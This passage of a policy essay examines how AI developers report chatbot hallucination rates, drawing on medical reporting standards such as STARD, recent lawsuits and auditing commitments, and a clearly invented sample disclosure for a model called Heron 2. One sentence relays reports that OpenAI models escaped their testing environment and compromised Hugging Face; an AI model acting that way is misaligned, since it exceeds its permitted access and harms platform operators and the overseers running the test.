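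Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October, after Florida had done so in June. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They say that ChatGPT, among other things, encouraged delusions, failed to discourage suicide and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI points to its protections for younger users. The claim about medical advice comes closest to hallucination, but the reported allegations concern promises of safety, not a published error rate. A court could therefore find for the states without deciding whether a figure such as 4.2% fairly described the error rate.

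The auditors may eventually matter more for error rates. Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The agreement implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Nothing announced so far includes error-rate claims in the auditors' remit. The standards could add them with little extra work, since an auditor already inside the company could compare a launch post with the test records and check that the number, the setting and the exclusions match.

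### Does punishing false numbers lead to silence?

Both settlements give companies a reason to publish less. Pieces has to explain its metrics only if it advertises them, and Workado needs evidence only for the claims it makes. Either could comply by deleting its number. A developer that calls its model "our most reliable yet" takes less legal risk than one that publishes a figure such as 5.8%, because US law treats much vague praise as sales talk that no sensible buyer relies on.

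There is little evidence that this has happened. OpenAI published absolute rates for GPT-5.2 in December 2025, after both settlements, and nothing in the public record links its later switch to relative reductions to either case. The consequences of the cases were also light, and neither company was fined. A company that stops publishing its absolute rate still faces risks. It needs evidence for factual claims such as "52.5% fewer hallucinated claims" or "hallucination-free", the promise that Stanford researchers tested in legal research tools. Hospitals and law firms can also refuse to buy from a company that won't give them a rate.

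The incentive is still bad, and mandatory reporting would remove it. If every large developer had to publish an error rate, a company couldn't avoid scrutiny by staying silent, and the penalty for false figures would push it towards better tests. The FDA's review of new diagnostic tests works somewhat like this, because a company that needs the agency's permission can't sell its test without submitting accuracy data.

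A law that required only "a hallucination rate" would achieve little, because a developer could still choose easy questions or the denominator that gives the lowest rate. The law would also have to require developers to report how they defined a hallucination, the counts behind the rate, where the questions came from, who or what graded the answers, and how they treated abstentions. The EU's experience suggests that agreeing on such details takes years, while developers release new models every few months.

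Regulators could already apply the terms that Texas negotiated with Pieces to every developer's existing claims. Under those terms, a company that advertises a metric must disclose its definition and how it was calculated. Developers could still choose not to publish error rates, but they couldn't advertise a low one without explaining how they got it. A law could also protect developers that make honest mistakes. SB 53 exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, and a similar exemption for error rates would let a company correct a flawed test without the correction being treated as an admission of wrongdoing.

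## Which conventions to adopt, with a full disclosure written out

AI developers could copy some of medicine's reporting rules unchanged, because a count or a confidence interval means the same thing for a blood test and a chatbot. Other rules were written for tests with one purpose and a yes-or-no result, so they don't fit a general language model. Most of the rules in this table come from the STARD list that Bossuyt and colleagues published in 2015.

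| Medical convention | Verdict | Version for a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Counts behind every percentage | Adopt | Numbers of prompts, answers and errors |
| 95% confidence interval | Adopt | An interval beside each rate, with a note on what it covers |
| Absolute rates for both groups | Adopt | The old and new models' rates as well as the reduction |
| Index test described well enough to repeat | Adopt | Model version, dates, effort setting, tools and system prompt |
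| Flow diagram | Adopt | Prompts sampled and excluded, with reasons |
| Funding and commercial interests | Adopt | Who paid for the test, and who makes the grader |
| Adverse events from testing | Adopt for agents | Any damage the model did during the test |
| Intended-use population | Adapt | Several named populations, with a rate for each |
| Threshold | Adapt | Error rates at several levels of abstention |
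| Reference standard | Adapt | A grader with its own measured sensitivity and specificity |
| Time between index test and reference standard | Adapt | Dates of the answers and of the marking |
| Registration | Adapt | A standing list of rates to publish for every major model |
| One sensitivity and one specificity | Drop | Keep them only for graders and yes-or-no tasks |
| One intended use | Drop | Name the uses for which the error rate is too high |

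Developers already have most of what the "adopt" rows call for. The row on adverse events matters mainly for agents, which can act on real systems during a test, unlike a chatbot answering questions about tax law. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* mentions reports that OpenAI models escaped their testing environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A company that publishes an agent's failure rate should also disclose any harm the test caused.

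STARD includes an item on timing because a disease can progress between the test and the biopsy. The correct answer to a question can also change between a chatbot's response and its grading. A chatbot may correctly name a country's finance minister on Monday, but if the minister resigns before a grader searches the web on Friday, the grader may mark the answer wrong.

If developers don't specify a single intended use, nobody can say whether a 4% error rate is good enough for something as broad as "answering questions". Developers could partly compensate by naming uses they consider unsafe at the measured rate, such as calculating a child's drug dose without checking it.

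### What existing proposals cover

No existing standard was written for the hallucination rate in a launch post, but several cover parts of it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a checklist for the part of a system card that covers benchmarks of dangerous chemical and biological knowledge. NIST's draft AI 800-2 gives general advice on automated benchmarks, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science adapted that advice for outside evaluators. In medicine, the TRIPOD-LLM guideline covers healthcare studies that develop or evaluate language models, and the CHART (Chatbot Assessment Reporting Tool) guideline covers studies of chatbots' health advice.

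| Proposal | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Number of items, exact model version, active safeguards, uncertainty, number of runs, whether anyone compared the grader with people | Exclusions, abstentions, later revisions |
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Uncertainty, details of the evaluation, claims limited to what the benchmark measures | Required repeat runs, severity of errors |
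| International Network | Grader checked against people, effort setting, versions of the test, separate data for tuning | Interpretation of results, tests of how likely a model is to behave in a given way |
| TRIPOD-LLM | Data, prompting, code, fairness, deployment | Product launches |
| CHART | Model identifier, access route, query dates, source of prompts, sample size | Product launches, chatbots outside health |

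STREAM is the best starting point because McCaslin and her co-authors designed it for system cards. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies, and supply a three-page template. They think the checklist would be fairly easy to extend to other subjects. For hallucination, a developer could replace the items on threats with a description of the population, then add the missing counts of exclusions and abstentions. The item on graders would also need strengthening, because a developer can satisfy the summary checklist by stating that it compared its grader with people, even if the comparison was too crude to correct the error rate.

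The NIST draft has a broader scope, but it covers benchmarks rather than samples of real use. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that the draft describes automated benchmarks as less effective for tasks that are subjective or change over time, which include many ordinary conversations.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that the draft treats repeat runs mainly as a way to trade cost against uncertainty. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time may always fail on the same tasks, so its owner can avoid assigning them, or it may fail on different tasks each time, which is much harder to manage. The Princeton researchers ran each task five times in a study of 14 models and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy. They also want evaluators to report how serious the failures were. Both practices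 would suit hallucination rates, though five runs per question require five times as much computing.

NIST is working on guidance for uplift studies, which measure how much a model improves what people can do, compared with the tools they already have. It published a draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), on 24 November for comment until 22 February. Such guidance could help developers that sell a model as a professional's assistant.

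The health guidelines contain useful details but have had little effect so far in the fields that reviewers have checked. *Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology* applied the TRIPOD-LLM checklist to 23 studies of kidney medicine and found that researchers often left out how they prompted the model and seldom shared their code. *Multiturn Large Language Model–Based Conversational Agents for Patients With Cancer and Caregivers* reviewed eight studies and found that none gave its prompts in full and only one cited a reporting guideline for language models. Some of these studies may have begun before the guidelines appeared.

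### A short disclosure for the public

The company, models and results in this example are all invented. Example AI is replacing its chatbot model, Heron 1, with Heron 2. Its launch post could include this:

> **How often Heron 2 gets facts wrong (invented example)**
>
> Example AI tested Heron 2 on a random sample of real requests for information, and an automatic grader found a major error in 144 of its 3,600 answers (4.0%). After correcting for the grader's mistakes, Example AI estimates that 3.0% of answers contain a major error, with a margin of error from 1.8% to 4.2%. On the same requests, the grader found major errors in 6.0% of Heron 1's answers. Heron 2 declined to answer 200 times, compared with 100 for Heron 1. Heron 2 did worst on law and tax, where the grader found a major error in 9% of answers, so any legal deadline it gives should be checked before use. These results are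 for English requests at the default setting, with web search on.

This disclosure is about as long as the paragraph of praise it would replace. It gives both the 4.0% and the corrected 3.0% because readers who saw only the lower figure would have to trust the company's correction.

### The technical version

The system card would contain the rest, starting with an account of every conversation:

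| | Heron 2 | Heron 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations sampled | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Excluded | 200 | 200 |
| Abstained | 200 | 100 |
| Answered | 3,600 | 3,700 |
| Answers marked as having a major error | 144 | 222 |
| Rate among answers (95% interval) | 4.0% (3.4% to 4.7%) | 6.0% (5.3% to 6.8%) |
| Rate corrected for the grader (95% interval) | 3.0% (1.8% to 4.2%) | 5.4% (4.1% to 6.7%) |

A second table would describe the test:

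| Component | Disclosure (invented) |
|---|---|
| Definition | A major error is a false or unsupported statement of fact that could lead someone to a wrong decision. An answer with several counts once. A hedged answer that names a specific fact counts as an answer. |
| Population | A random sample of English requests for information that users sent to Heron 1 from 1 to 14 September 2026. The users had agreed to this use, and Example AI kept the conversations out of training. |
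| Exclusions | 90 requests had no checkable answer, 70 depended on a file that Example AI no longer held, and the test software crashed on 40. |
| Configuration | Heron 2.0.3, default effort, web search on, the same system prompt as the product. Answers collected 5 to 7 October and marked by 9 October. |
| Grader | Another company's model, with web search. The card gives its version and full instructions. |
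| Grader's accuracy | People marked 1,200 other answers. The grader caught 170 of the 200 with a major error (85%) and cleared 985 of the 1,000 without one (98.5%). |
| Main comparison, chosen in advance | Both models answered 3,550 of the requests. Both were wrong on 80, only Heron 1 on 120 and only Heron 2 on 60. Heron 2's error rate was 1.7 points lower (1.0 to 2.4). |
| Known weakness | The 200 wrong answers used to check the grader came from earlier tests and may be easier to spot than new errors. |

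The corrected rate comes from the Rogan–Gladen formula, (0.040 + 0.985 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.985 − 1), which gives 3.0%. Putting both ends of the 3.4% to 4.7% interval through the same formula gives 2.3% to 3.8%, but that would treat the grader's sensitivity and specificity as exactly known. Example AI estimated them from 1,200 answers, so they have uncertainty too. If $p$ is the corrected rate, an approximate formula that includes it is

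$$\text{variance of } p \approx \frac{\text{var(apparent rate)} + (1-p)^2\,\text{var(specificity)} + p^2\,\text{var(sensitivity)}}{(\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1)^2}$$

This widens the interval to 1.8% to 4.2%. Uncertainty about specificity contributes more to the width than the sampling of the 3,600 answers does. To get a more precise rate, Example AI should therefore pay people to check more right answers before it adds more conversations.

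The two corrected intervals overlap slightly, but a mistake in the grader's estimated specificity would move both rates in the same direction. The comparison on shared requests is better evidence, and it shows a clear improvement, though the gap is 1.7 points rather than the 2.0 points between the headline rates. Heron 1 answered 150 requests on which Heron 2 abstained and got 22 of them wrong, so part of the difference between 6.0% and 4.0% comes from Heron 2 abstaining more often.

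The exclusions could hide some errors. If Heron 2 had answered all 110 requests lost to missing files and crashes, and had gotten every one wrong, its measured error rate would have been 6.8%. That is very unlikely, but readers can calculate this upper limit only if Example AI publishes the reasons for the exclusions as well as their number.

Subgroups come next:

| Subject | Abstained | Answered | Major errors | Rate (95% interval) |
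|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday questions | 60 | 2,000 | 40 | 2.0% (1.5% to 2.7%) |
| Software and technology | 40 | 800 | 52 | 6.5% (5.0% to 8.4%) |
| Health | 50 | 500 | 25 | 5.0% (3.4% to 7.3%) |
| Law and tax | 50 | 300 | 27 | 9.0% (6.3% to 12.8%) |

These rates are uncorrected. If the grader is equally accurate in every subject, the corrected rate is still 9.0% for law and tax but only 0.6% for everyday questions, because about 30 of the 40 errors flagged in everyday questions would be false alarms. Heron 2 would then be 15 times as likely to make a major error on a legal question as on an everyday one, compared with 4.5 times in the table. The grader may well be less accurate on legal questions than on everyday ones, so Example AI should check the grader's accuracy in each subject before publishing corrected subgroup rates.

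The last table shows how the rate changes with the settings, all on the same 3,800 requests:

| Setting | Abstained | Answered | Major errors | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low effort | 170 | 3,630 | 196 | 5.4% |
| Default | 200 | 3,600 | 144 | 4.0% |
| High effort | 220 | 3,580 | 132 | 3.7% |
| Default, web search off | 420 | 3,380 | 304 | 9.0% |
| Default, told that a wrong answer costs 3 points | 570 | 3,230 | 81 | 2.5% |

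The default row and the last row give two points on an abstention curve, and other penalties would add more. The card would end with a change log:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 12 October 2026 | First published, with rates of 4.1% for Heron 2 (147 errors) and 6.1% for Heron 1 (224 errors). |
| 30 October 2026 | Example AI corrected the grader's instructions on rounded numbers, regraded every answer from both models and checked the grader's accuracy again. For Heron 2, five verdicts changed from wrong to right and two from right to wrong. The new rates are 4.0% and 6.0%. |

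### Leaked questions, frequent updates and inattentive readers

Developers who worry about leaking their test questions can publish a full disclosure like the one above, which contains no questions. A developer that samples new conversations for each model and keeps them out of training also has less to fear from leaks than one that reuses a benchmark for years.

When details are too sensitive to publish, McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the developer show them to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and print that party's statement in the system card. An outside body can also keep the test questions hidden from developers. In July 2026 NIST launched AI Technology Evaluation, a programme that tests models on data their developers haven't seen. Kelley (2026), in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, describes it as covering select areas. It will start with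 models that handle images as well as text, so it won't produce a hallucination rate for chatbots soon.

Dating each rate answers a second objection, that models change faster than anyone can test them, because an old rate misleads people only if they take it for a current one. *Safety and quality of public chatbots for lung cancer prognostic information*, which follows the CHART guideline, states that its results describe what the chatbots produced during a defined period and are not permanent rankings. A developer could likewise report when it measured its rate, and remove the rate from advertising when the default model changes.

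Repeating the test need not be slow either. Collecting and grading 3,800 responses is automatic. Checking the grader on 1,200 answers would take people about 200 hours, at ten minutes each, but the developer could split that work among several checkers and use a smaller sample for a minor update. The International Network recommends numbering versions of a test in a way that distinguishes a redesign from a bug fix. With those numbers, readers could also tell whether an October rate can be compared with a December one.

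Most readers will never open the technical version, and some will misread the short one. The technical detail still helps them indirectly, because journalists, corporate buyers and rival companies will read it and complain about what they find. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) asks NIST to acknowledge that people without technical training use evaluation results, and points out that insurers and regulators increasingly rely on these results. A developer should test the short version on ordinary users before a launch, and revise the wording if many of them conclude that Heron 2 is wrong 9% of the time.

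### The first honest company

A harder objection to answer is that the first company to publish a full disclosure will look worst. From the same test, Example AI could truthfully have advertised "a third fewer errors", an error rate of 2.5% (with the cautious instruction) or one of 2.0% (on everyday questions). If a rival publishes its own most flattering number, a newspaper comparing the two companies will make Heron 2's 4.0% look bad, and customers may switch to a less accurate model.

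There is little evidence on how large this penalty would be. Nothing in the public record shows that OpenAI lost customers by publishing its 5.8% rate for GPT-5.2, though it later stopped publishing such rates.

A company could reduce the risk by also publishing the flattering figure, clearly labelled, so that readers can compare equivalent figures. It would be better for several companies to start on the same day, so that none has to go first. The six that have agreed to hire outside auditors under the White House Accord could settle on one definition and one table. An outside tester could also pressure companies to act by running the same questions on all their models, though it would have no access to their users' conversations.

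### Did STARD improve reporting?

Medicine's experience suggests that a voluntary checklist improves reporting only slightly. *Reporting quality of diagnostic accuracy studies* (Korevaar, van Enst and colleagues, 2014) combined 16 evaluations covering 1,496 articles. In the evaluations that used the full 2003 STARD checklist, the average number of items reported ranged from 9.1 to 14.3 out of 25. Articles published after STARD appeared reported 1.4 more items than earlier ones (95% interval 0.65 to 2.18). A later synthesis of 14 reviews found that studies reported about 53% of the 2015 STARD checklist on average, with no clear improvement over time.

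Journals can do more than recommend a checklist. *Radiology*, a leading journal in its field, made reporting checklists compulsory in February 2016. Stahl, Tietz and colleagues (2023), in *Has the quality of reporting improved since it became mandatory*, compared 39 of its articles from 2015 with 27 from 2019, and found that the median rose from 18.0 to 19.5 of 29 items. The overall gain was therefore again small, but some items changed a great deal. *European Radiology* endorsed STARD over the same years without making it compulsory, and *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting* gives comparable figures:

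| Share of articles that included | *Radiology*, 2015 and 2019 | *European Radiology*, 2015 and 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| A flow diagram | 38%, 96% | 21%, 50% |
| A two-by-two table | 5%, 11% | 10%, 19% |
| Statistical methods for estimating or comparing accuracy | 67%, 59% | 29%, 60% |
| Access to the full protocol | 59%, 67% | 10%, 29% |

The compulsory checklist probably helped with flow diagrams, which rose by 58 percentage points in *Radiology* and 29 in the other journal. Reporting also improved without compulsion, so the rule doesn't explain the whole increase. It did little for the two-by-two table, which only three of the 27 articles in 2019 included, and the share of articles explaining how researchers had handled missing data fell from 31% to 22%. An editor can easily see whether an article has a diagram, but has to read the methods closely to notice that they don't explain the missing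 data.

Editors' scrutiny may improve reporting more than their instructions to authors do. *Quality of reporting in cardiac MRI, CT and SPECT diagnostic accuracy studies* found that reporting improved after 2003 for two kinds of heart scan and stayed the same for a third. Better reporting was more closely associated with a journal's impact factor, which measures how often researchers cite its articles, than with whether the journal mentioned STARD to authors. High-impact journals may have stricter reviewers, or they may attract more careful researchers.

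AI developers should fill in a fixed table rather than discuss a list of topics, because anyone can spot an empty cell labelled "number of prompts" and a reporter can easily ask about it.

### Who could do the work of journals

A journal has power over researchers because it can refuse to publish their papers. AI developers publish on their own websites, so no editor can reject their reports.

Large customers come closest to having that power. A hospital group, bank or government department could refuse to consider a model until its developer had filled in the table. NIST already expects its benchmark guidance to inform purchasing decisions, and a purchasing department can add the table to its tender documents without a new law. A small law firm lacks this leverage, but it would benefit if the developer published the completed table it had given the hospital.

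Customers can check whether the cells are filled in, but only someone with access to the test records, such as an outside auditor, can check whether the numbers are true. Independent researchers can score what companies publish. For example, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* compared three system cards from spring 2025 with STREAM. Publishing a score for every major launch would cost little, and a poor score would embarrass the developer. Companies that run leaderboards could also refuse to list a developer's own figure without its counts.

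News outlets could start immediately, since most people learn a model's hallucination rate from them. A newspaper that already gives the sample size of an opinion poll could do the same when it covers a launch post, by stating how many questions the developer asked the model or reporting that the company wouldn't say.
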